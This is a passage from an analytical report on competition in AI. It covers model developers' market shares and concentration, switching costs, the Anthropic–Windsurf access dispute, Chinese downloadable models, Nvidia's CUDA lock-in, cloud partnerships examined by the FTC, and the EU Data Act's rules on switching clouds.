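| Kharazian | Share of businesses paying each developer, October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Businesses outside Ramp; models bought as part of a cloud bill |
| OpenRouter | Tokens, week of November 23, 2026 | Downloadable models 78%, closed models 22% | Large companies with their own contracts; developers' own apps |
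| OpenRouter | Spending, 2026 | Closed models nearly 75% | The same buyers |

The two OpenRouter results imply that buyers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for downloadable ones. Buyers use downloadable models for much of their high-volume work but still spend most of their money on closed models.

The HHI for business spending on APIs rose from about 0.28 in 2025 to 0.41 in 2026, according to Menlo's figures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) reports the opposite trend, with the index falling from 0.46 to 0.21 over three years. Du's data come partly from OpenRouter and end before most of 2026, so both trends could be accurate for different buyers and periods. All four values are above the American threshold of 0.18.

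Kharazian's data show more use of competing developers than the Azure records could. In October, 56.8% of the businesses paid for some form of AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of those paying for AI. The data don't show how evenly these businesses divided their work between the two, and some may have bought only a few subscriptions.

Shares change quickly even though few teams leave a provider. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic went from 40% of API spending to 55% in a year while Google fell from 21% to 9%. Growth explains much of this. Total business spending on deployed AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion, so more than 80% of it was new. A developer can take the lead by winning new projects while its competitors keep their old ones. The biggest buyers also have an outsized effect, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's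 and Anthropic's revenue, according to Kharazian.

### Why easier switching can raise concentration

Two models, A and B, each hold half of a market whose customers cannot switch. The HHI is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. A common format then lets everyone switch freely, and 80% of customers prefer A. A's share rises to 80%, and the HHI rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The market is more concentrated, but buyers are better off. If the original split was unrelated to their preferences, half of them had been using the model they liked less.

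A year later B releases a better model, and 80% of buyers now prefer it. The shares reverse and the HHI stays at 0.68. Each company has averaged half of the market over the two years, and neither could keep its lead without improving its model. In the locked-in market the HHI would have stayed at 0.50, which looks healthier, but both companies could have neglected their models without losing buyers.

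Easy switching also limits prices. If a buyer values model A's better answers at $10,000 a year and switching to model B costs $2,000, A's provider can charge up to $12,000 more than B's over that year before the buyer leaves. If switching costs $60,000, A's provider can charge up to $70,000 more, and up to $50,000 more even if B becomes better by the same $10,000.

On November 30, 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that Google reached 51.5% of combined spending on the two companies' models, up more than 10 percentage points in a week, after launching Gemini 4 Neon. Among Ramp's customers, a change in the lead took months. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) still showed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 35.2%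 to 30.6%.

The 80/20 example assumes that B can afford to train another model while it holds only 20% of the market. Easy switching takes revenue from a developer when it needs money to catch up. Investors can make up the shortfall for a while, but if they stop, A keeps its 80% because no challenger is left.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was reportedly planning to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, whose coding application let programmers choose among several models. In early June, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic had limited computing capacity and wanted to use it for long-term customers.

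Windsurf could still offer Gemini and other models, and it discounted Gemini to encourage its use. But many programmers wanted Claude. Windsurf bought some access through other hosts, which did not have enough capacity, and asked customers to connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another coding company, bought it instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

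The common format helped Windsurf replace Claude, but it gave the company no right to keep buying Claude. Using a second host only partly protects a customer from losing access to a closed model, because the host sells the model under a contract with the developer. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same closed model charged nearly identical prices, probably because those contracts required it.

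Competition law would have offered Windsurf little help. Windsurf could operate without Claude, though less comfortably, so Claude would probably not have counted as indispensable under the test from the Microsoft case. Anthropic's API might count as a platform built for others, in which case Windsurf would not have to prove indispensability in Europe. But the duty to supply applies only to dominant companies, and Anthropic was not obviously dominant in 2025.

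American courts are even more reluctant to require a firm to deal with its competitors. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three ski mountains in Aspen and had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. In 2004 the Court described that case as near the outer limit of what the law forbids.

A buyer's legal claim to a model therefore weakens as the model becomes easier to replace. This is reasonable for the claims company, which can use several models equally well, but harder on a business whose customers ask for Claude by name. Such a business could negotiate a contract requiring six months' notice, but a startup may lack the bargaining power to get one.

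### Downloadable models as a fallback

A developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. The claims company could run such a model itself or pay any host that offers it. In late 2025, 14 downloadable models on OpenRouter each had at least ten hosts, according to Demirer and colleagues. If one host cut it off, the company could switch to another the same day and keep its prompts and test results, because the model would be the same.

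The best downloadable models are good enough for most work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they trail the best closed models by about four months on average. Mozilla promotes open software, but a ranking from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had closed models in the top four places on September 1 and downloadable models in the next four. A four-month lag hardly matters for handling insurance claims, but it matters more to programmers who want the best model available, as Windsurf's customers did.

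This fallback depends heavily on China. In the week ending November 22, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early December, the only American downloadable model in the top ten was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in ninth place. Hosts were offering the ranked version for free.

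A company that runs a Chinese model on American computers doesn't have to send any data to China. But the model might write insecure code or give slanted answers in ways its user can't easily detect, which is a good reason for caution in sensitive work. The claims company could replace such a model quickly by specifying a different model name and rerunning its tests. A company that has trained its own product on top of a Chinese model would find it harder to switch, because it would have to repeat the training.

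According to Mozilla, in the summer of 2026 Washington debated banning downloadable models but decided against it. A ban on Chinese models would reduce competition if it took effect before there were good American substitutes. An American company that could no longer use DeepSeek might have to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both would know it had fewer alternatives. More American downloadable models would ease this problem, but somebody has to pay to develop them. Hosts can sell access to a downloadable model without sharing much revenue with its developer, which gives the developer a reason to keep its next model closed.

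### Will one or two developers dominate?

One reason to expect a few developers to dominate is the cost of training the best models. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, while the number of developers of downloadable models kept growing. Another reason is that buyers pay heavily for small advantages. Kharazian found that the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic received 69.5% of spending in October 2026.

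The developers also compete with their own customers. Menlo estimates that annual spending on the developers' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year. The rest of the coding market grew as well, to $10 billion, but an independent coding company may have to buy its model from the competitor that is taking its customers. Cloud companies' investments in the leading developers add another advantage that a common request format does not reduce.

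Falling prices are the best evidence on the other side. Demirer and colleagues report that after two years, the cheapest model that could match GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% from January to November 2026, though part of that drop came from buyers moving to cheaper models. A company with enough money can also still enter the market. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

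Different developers also lead in different kinds of work, which makes it harder for one to take the whole market. But a developer could still dominate a single use. On OpenRouter in 2025, the HHI was between 0.3 and 0.5 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 0.8 for translation, all higher than for the service as a whole.

The evidence so far fits a market where a few leaders keep overtaking one another better than it fits a secure monopoly. Dominance by two companies is more likely than dominance by one. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of business API spending rose from 67% to 86% in a year. Buyers who can move freely between two companies can leave either one if it raises its price, but if both raise prices together, they need Google, SpaceXAI or a good downloadable model.

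A larger uncertainty is whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it achieves this speedup. Companies list many dangers in prospectuses for legal reasons, but Anthropic leads in business spending and still does not treat its lead as safe. If several developers achieved the speedup at about the same time, they could keep overtaking one another. If one achieved it well before the others, the four-month lag could become a gap that nobody closes. A common format would then let buyers switch to the leader, but it would give them no reason to switch back.

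## Computing power: chips, clouds and antitrust

The claims company can try another model by changing a few settings, but nearly every model it could choose runs on chips from a few designers, in a few companies' data centers. A common request format does not change who owns the chips, but it could weaken the chip and cloud companies indirectly by letting a model developer change chips or clouds without disturbing its customers.

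### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Nvidia's 90% share in 2023 covered only graphics processors (GPUs), not the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. A broader measure adds up the computing capacity of all AI chips in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's performance as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. The world total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

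| What the share measures | Leading companies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, by chip designer | Nvidia, roughly 60% | Start of 2026 |
| AI computing capacity, by owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | End of 2025 |
| Capacity of hyperscale data centers, the largest sites, for all kinds of computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, just under 60% together | 2025 |
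| Business spending on cloud infrastructure of all kinds | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | End of 2025 |

Nvidia's share alone contributes 0.36 to the HHI for chip design. The three cloud shares contribute only 0.14, so cloud services as a whole fall below the American threshold of 0.18. But most cloud spending has little to do with AI, and ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners held 63% of capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

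The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the top three companies' combined share had been rising by about a percentage point a year. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts it at 67% by mid-2026, a large jump in six months that may be partly due to a narrower definition of the market.

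Companies also use chips they don't own. Anthropic, for example, trains models on chips that count as Google's or Amazon's. A newcomer can still enter the cloud market. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, grew from almost nothing to one of the ten largest providers in two years, though its quarterly revenue of $1.5 billion was little more than 1% of the market's total.

### From PyTorch to the chip

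Suppose Mei is training a model with the PyTorch toolkit. One step multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights, the numbers the model learns.

1. Mei writes the multiplication as a single line of PyTorch. The line does not name a chip maker.
2. PyTorch checks what kind of chip holds the data and passes the job to its back end for that chip.
3. On an Nvidia chip, the back end calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of fast multiplication routines. A routine that runs on the chip is called a kernel.
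4. If Mei has written a kernel of her own, Nvidia's compiler turns it into an intermediate code called PTX, and Nvidia's driver turns the PTX into instructions for her particular chip.
5. The chip's thousands of cores do the multiplication in parallel. If she is using many chips, another Nvidia library combines their results.

CUDA is Nvidia's name for the programming language, libraries and tools in steps 3 to 5. It works only with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated that four million developers were using it in May 2023, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

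Mei's line of PyTorch is therefore portable, even though the software beneath it is tied to one kind of chip. This matters little if she uses only standard steps, because other chip makers have also written back ends. But the developers of the largest models write their own kernels for the steps that take the most time, and must rewrite them for each new kind of chip.

### Alternatives to CUDA

AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in GPUs, offers software called ROCm, which has a counterpart for most parts of CUDA. ROCm's programming language is so similar to CUDA's that a tool can convert much CUDA code automatically. PyTorch uses the device name "cuda" for AMD's chips too, so many scripts written for Nvidia's chips run unchanged.

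Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write a kernel once in a higher-level language based on Python. Its compiler then produces code for either Nvidia's or AMD's chips. PyTorch can also generate Triton kernels automatically. But the fastest way to divide up the data depends on each chip's memory, so a kernel that runs on both may need to be tuned separately for each to run well.

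A third approach is to run existing CUDA programs on other chips. AMD once funded a project that did this, ZLUDA, but it ended its support and in 2024 asked the developer to withdraw the code. Nvidia's licence forbids reverse-engineering CUDA's output to run it on other companies' chips. Honeywell could, on its own, build an adapter for IBM software, but anyone who tries the same with CUDA risks a legal dispute.

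Tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in December 2024 show how much the software gap could slow AMD's chips. AMD's MI300X was rated at about 1,307 trillion operations per second in a common number format, and Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion. When multiplying tables of numbers, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its rated speed, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73%. AMD has since improved its ROCm software, and the gap is probably smaller now.

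AMD has also paid heavily for customers. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough chips and AMD met other targets. An offer this large suggests that buyers' reasons for staying with Nvidia are strong when taken together, though software is only one of them.

### Links between chips

Large models need many chips working together, so the connection between them matters almost as much as the chips. Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they work almost as one. In 2024 a group including AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft began an open alternative, UALink. Its first specification, published in April 2025, supports up to 1,024 connected chips.

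A month later Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to NVLink. Nvidia decides who gets a licence, and a system that uses it still contains some Nvidia parts. Amazon belongs to the UALink group, but in December 2025 it said that its future Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion. This gives Amazon a proven link for its own chips and gives Nvidia sales in racks that might otherwise have contained none of its products. UALink would let several makers' chips and switches compete under shared rules rather than terms set by Nvidia.

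### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek had a stronger reason than most to leave CUDA, because American export controls limit the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can buy. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies the chips that DeepSeek cannot buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. They included those for multiplication and for communication between chips, which are among the parts that CUDA ties to Nvidia.

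On December 1, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as production code rather than a demonstration. According to DeepSeek's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), half of the replies to requests averaging 98,440 tokens began within 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

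DeepSeek also reported a throughput of 929,600 input tokens per second for each chip card, but 97.2% of that input was text that the system had already processed and stored. The figure for new text was 26,030. These results show that Huawei's system is good enough for a busy service, but without the same test on Nvidia's chips, they don't show that it matches Nvidia's. They also don't measure training, which is harder to move to different chips.

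When DeepSeek rewrote its kernels for another chip, its customers did not have to change anything, because a request specifies the model and not the chip. The open interface to the model therefore helped loosen the bottleneck in chips. If most AI work runs through a few developers that can also afford to rewrite their kernels, the four million CUDA developers protect Nvidia less than one might expect from their number.

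A university laboratory with two programmers has no such choice, though it can now reuse DeepSeek's code. Researchers have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* is an investor's count of the chips named in research papers. Mentions of AMD rose from 251 to 472 in a year and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remained far ahead.

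DeepSeek may also be exchanging one dependence for another, since Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. Similarly, a developer elsewhere that left CUDA for Amazon's Trainium could become more dependent on Amazon. Many clouds offer Nvidia's chips, but when the FTC's staff wrote their report, Amazon's and Google's AI chips were available only through those companies' clouds. This is changing for Google's chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom planned to sell to outside customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026).

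### The FTC's report on cloud partnerships

The FTC's staff studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, using internal documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. The commitments have grown enormously since the report came out in January 2025:

| Partnership | Investment by January 2025 | Developer's cloud commitment in the report | More recent commitment |
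|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion, announced in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |

Much of the money in these deals returned to the investor as payment for computing. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of funds, the company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself, so it was risking less than the size of the investment suggested.

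Besides shares and revenue, the cloud companies gained, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted on decisions, access to the developers' technology, and confidential sales figures. In at least one case, the developer could not release a model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company valued its partnership as a "crystal ball" for seeing what AI developers would need from data centers years ahead.

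FTC staff had three worries. Partners might take computing capacity and skilled staff that other developers needed. Contracts and specialized chips might make it hard for a developer to leave. And the cloud companies, which were building their own models, might use what they learned to compete with their partners. There was some evidence for the first worry, since one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods.

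The staff did not estimate how much harm any of this caused or assess whether it was illegal. Two commissioners dissented in part. One of their statements, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), stresses AI's promise for innovation and growth. Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days later.

### Less exclusive, but harder to leave

OpenAI once had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. New terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April let it sell its products through any cloud, although they still launch first on Microsoft's unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. By October, OpenAI's models were available on all three large American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud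 Platforms* (2026).

Investors now also back more than one developer. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI (陆, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, 2026). Anthropic's backers now include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). No developer is tied to a single cloud, but the same few companies have stakes in the two leading developers.

Cloud providers also depend on AI developers. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11%. That gives OpenAI bargaining power that a startup renting a few hundred GPUs lacks.

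Minimum payments have replaced exclusivity in cloud contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up what Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, so if Anthropic stopped using Google's cloud two years early, it would still owe about $33 billion. Kahn points out that most of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave with little notice.

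Technical obstacles also make switching clouds difficult. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019. Even if better standards cut such a move to a week, they would not reduce what Anthropic has promised to pay.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

Authorities in four jurisdictions have examined Nvidia, for rather different reasons:

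| Authority | Suspected harm | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Penalizing customers that also buy competitors' chips; pressing them to buy networking equipment with GPUs | Press reports of an inquiry since 2024; no lawsuit by the end of 2025 |
| European Commission | After buying Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs, making Nvidia's chips work less well with competing software | Cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024 |
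| French competition authority | Developers' dependence on CUDA; Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave | Searched Nvidia's French offices in 2023; no charges announced by the end of 2025 |
| China's market regulator | Breaking the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, which required fair supply and continued interoperability | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025; inquiry continued |

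If the American theory is true, the problem it describes is the easiest to fix. A court could order Nvidia to stop charging customers more, or delivering to them later, when they also buy from AMD. Nvidia has denied doing this and says it wins on merit.

China's case is hard to separate from its trade dispute with the United States. The regulator announced its preliminary finding while the two governments were holding trade talks, and American export controls had already stopped Nvidia from supplying its best chips to China.

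France raised the problem closest to interoperability, but an order like the one against Microsoft would probably achieve less here. Sun and Samba needed secret protocols, whereas Nvidia already publishes documentation for CUDA and PTX. Its competitors lack both the right to run Nvidia's libraries on their own chips and the years of tuning that make those libraries fast. An authority could strike out the licence terms that forbid translating CUDA programs to run on other chips, which would help projects like ZLUDA. If it forced Nvidia to give away the libraries, Nvidia would object, as Microsoft did, that this reduces the incentive to invest. Nvidia would have a stronger case than Microsoft did, because cuBLAS is valuable for its engineering and not just because everybody uses it.

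### The Data Act's rules on leaving a cloud

The EU's Data Act regulates how customers switch cloud providers. Since September 12, 2025, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until January 12, 2027, the provider can charge no more than its own costs for the move, and after that it can charge nothing.

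Providers of basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help a customer who switches get comparable results from the new provider. Providers of other services, such as managed databases, must offer open interfaces and support common European standards once these exist. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some customized services under older contracts.

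At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, a medical research group would pay $50,000 to move a petabyte of scans out of a cloud. That charge is significant for the group but trivial for a leading AI developer, and from January 2027 the move would be free. The Act still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it does not make software written for Trainium run on another company's chip. It will therefore help ordinary businesses most, because their main obstacles are fees and slow transfers.

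### Whether scale is the real cause

Many people in the industry would say that computing power is concentrated because it is so expensive, and that incompatibility is a side issue. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital investments in 2026 and Microsoft about $175 billion, according to 陆. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of AI models depends mostly on how much computing goes into training them. If so, only companies that can raise such sums will compete to build the best models, whatever standards they use.

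If all AI software ran equally well on every chip, more buyers would choose AMD, and Nvidia might have to cut its prices. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips for both, so a shortage of its capacity would still limit supply. The largest buyers would also still be the companies that can spend $200 billion a year, and they would gain most from lower prices.

Google's position supports this view. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. TPUs do not run CUDA, but this incompatibility did not stop a company with Google's money and engineers from building an alternative.

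Scale explains Nvidia's lead less well. AMD is a large company, uses the same manufacturer and has sold chips with better specifications, yet Nvidia has kept its gross margin above 70%. Software that works only with Nvidia's chips is plausibly part of the reason. Interoperability could therefore reduce Nvidia's power over its customers a fair amount, though it could do very little to change who buys its chips.

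### What other remedies could do

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Software or data tied to one chip or cloud | Building costs and long contracts |
| Non-discrimination rules | A supplier that favours its own products or punishes buyers for using a rival | Shortages, and high prices that apply to everyone |
| Separation | A cloud company that competes with the developers renting from it | The cost of building data centers |
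| Merger control | Purchases of competitors or of companies they depend on | Growth without mergers |
| Public computing capacity | Researchers and startups that cannot pay | The chip designer's position, if the state buys its chips |

A non-discrimination rule would help startups like those that could not get GPUs in 2023. Internal documents in the FTC's report describe a few large customers receiving steep discounts and using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. The rule could reserve some capacity for small buyers or limit the discounts. However, a customer that commits to ten years of purchases deserves a lower price for that commitment, which a startup cannot make.

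Separation would go further, for example by barring cloud companies from owning stakes in AI developers or building competing models. It would remove the temptation to misuse a partner's confidential information, but it would also cut off a source of money that helped Anthropic and OpenAI become serious competitors to Google. Separation looks more attractive now than it would have in 2023 because Anthropic can now raise money by selling shares to the public.

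Merger control worked against Nvidia once. In 2021 the FTC sued to stop it from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. But companies have found ways to get much of the benefit of a merger without buying the business. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of an AI startup and, in several cases, paid to license its technology.

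Public computing capacity is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses the cost of scale. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 AI chips for researchers and companies to share. That is enough to train a useful model but less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Nvidia supplied all the chips.
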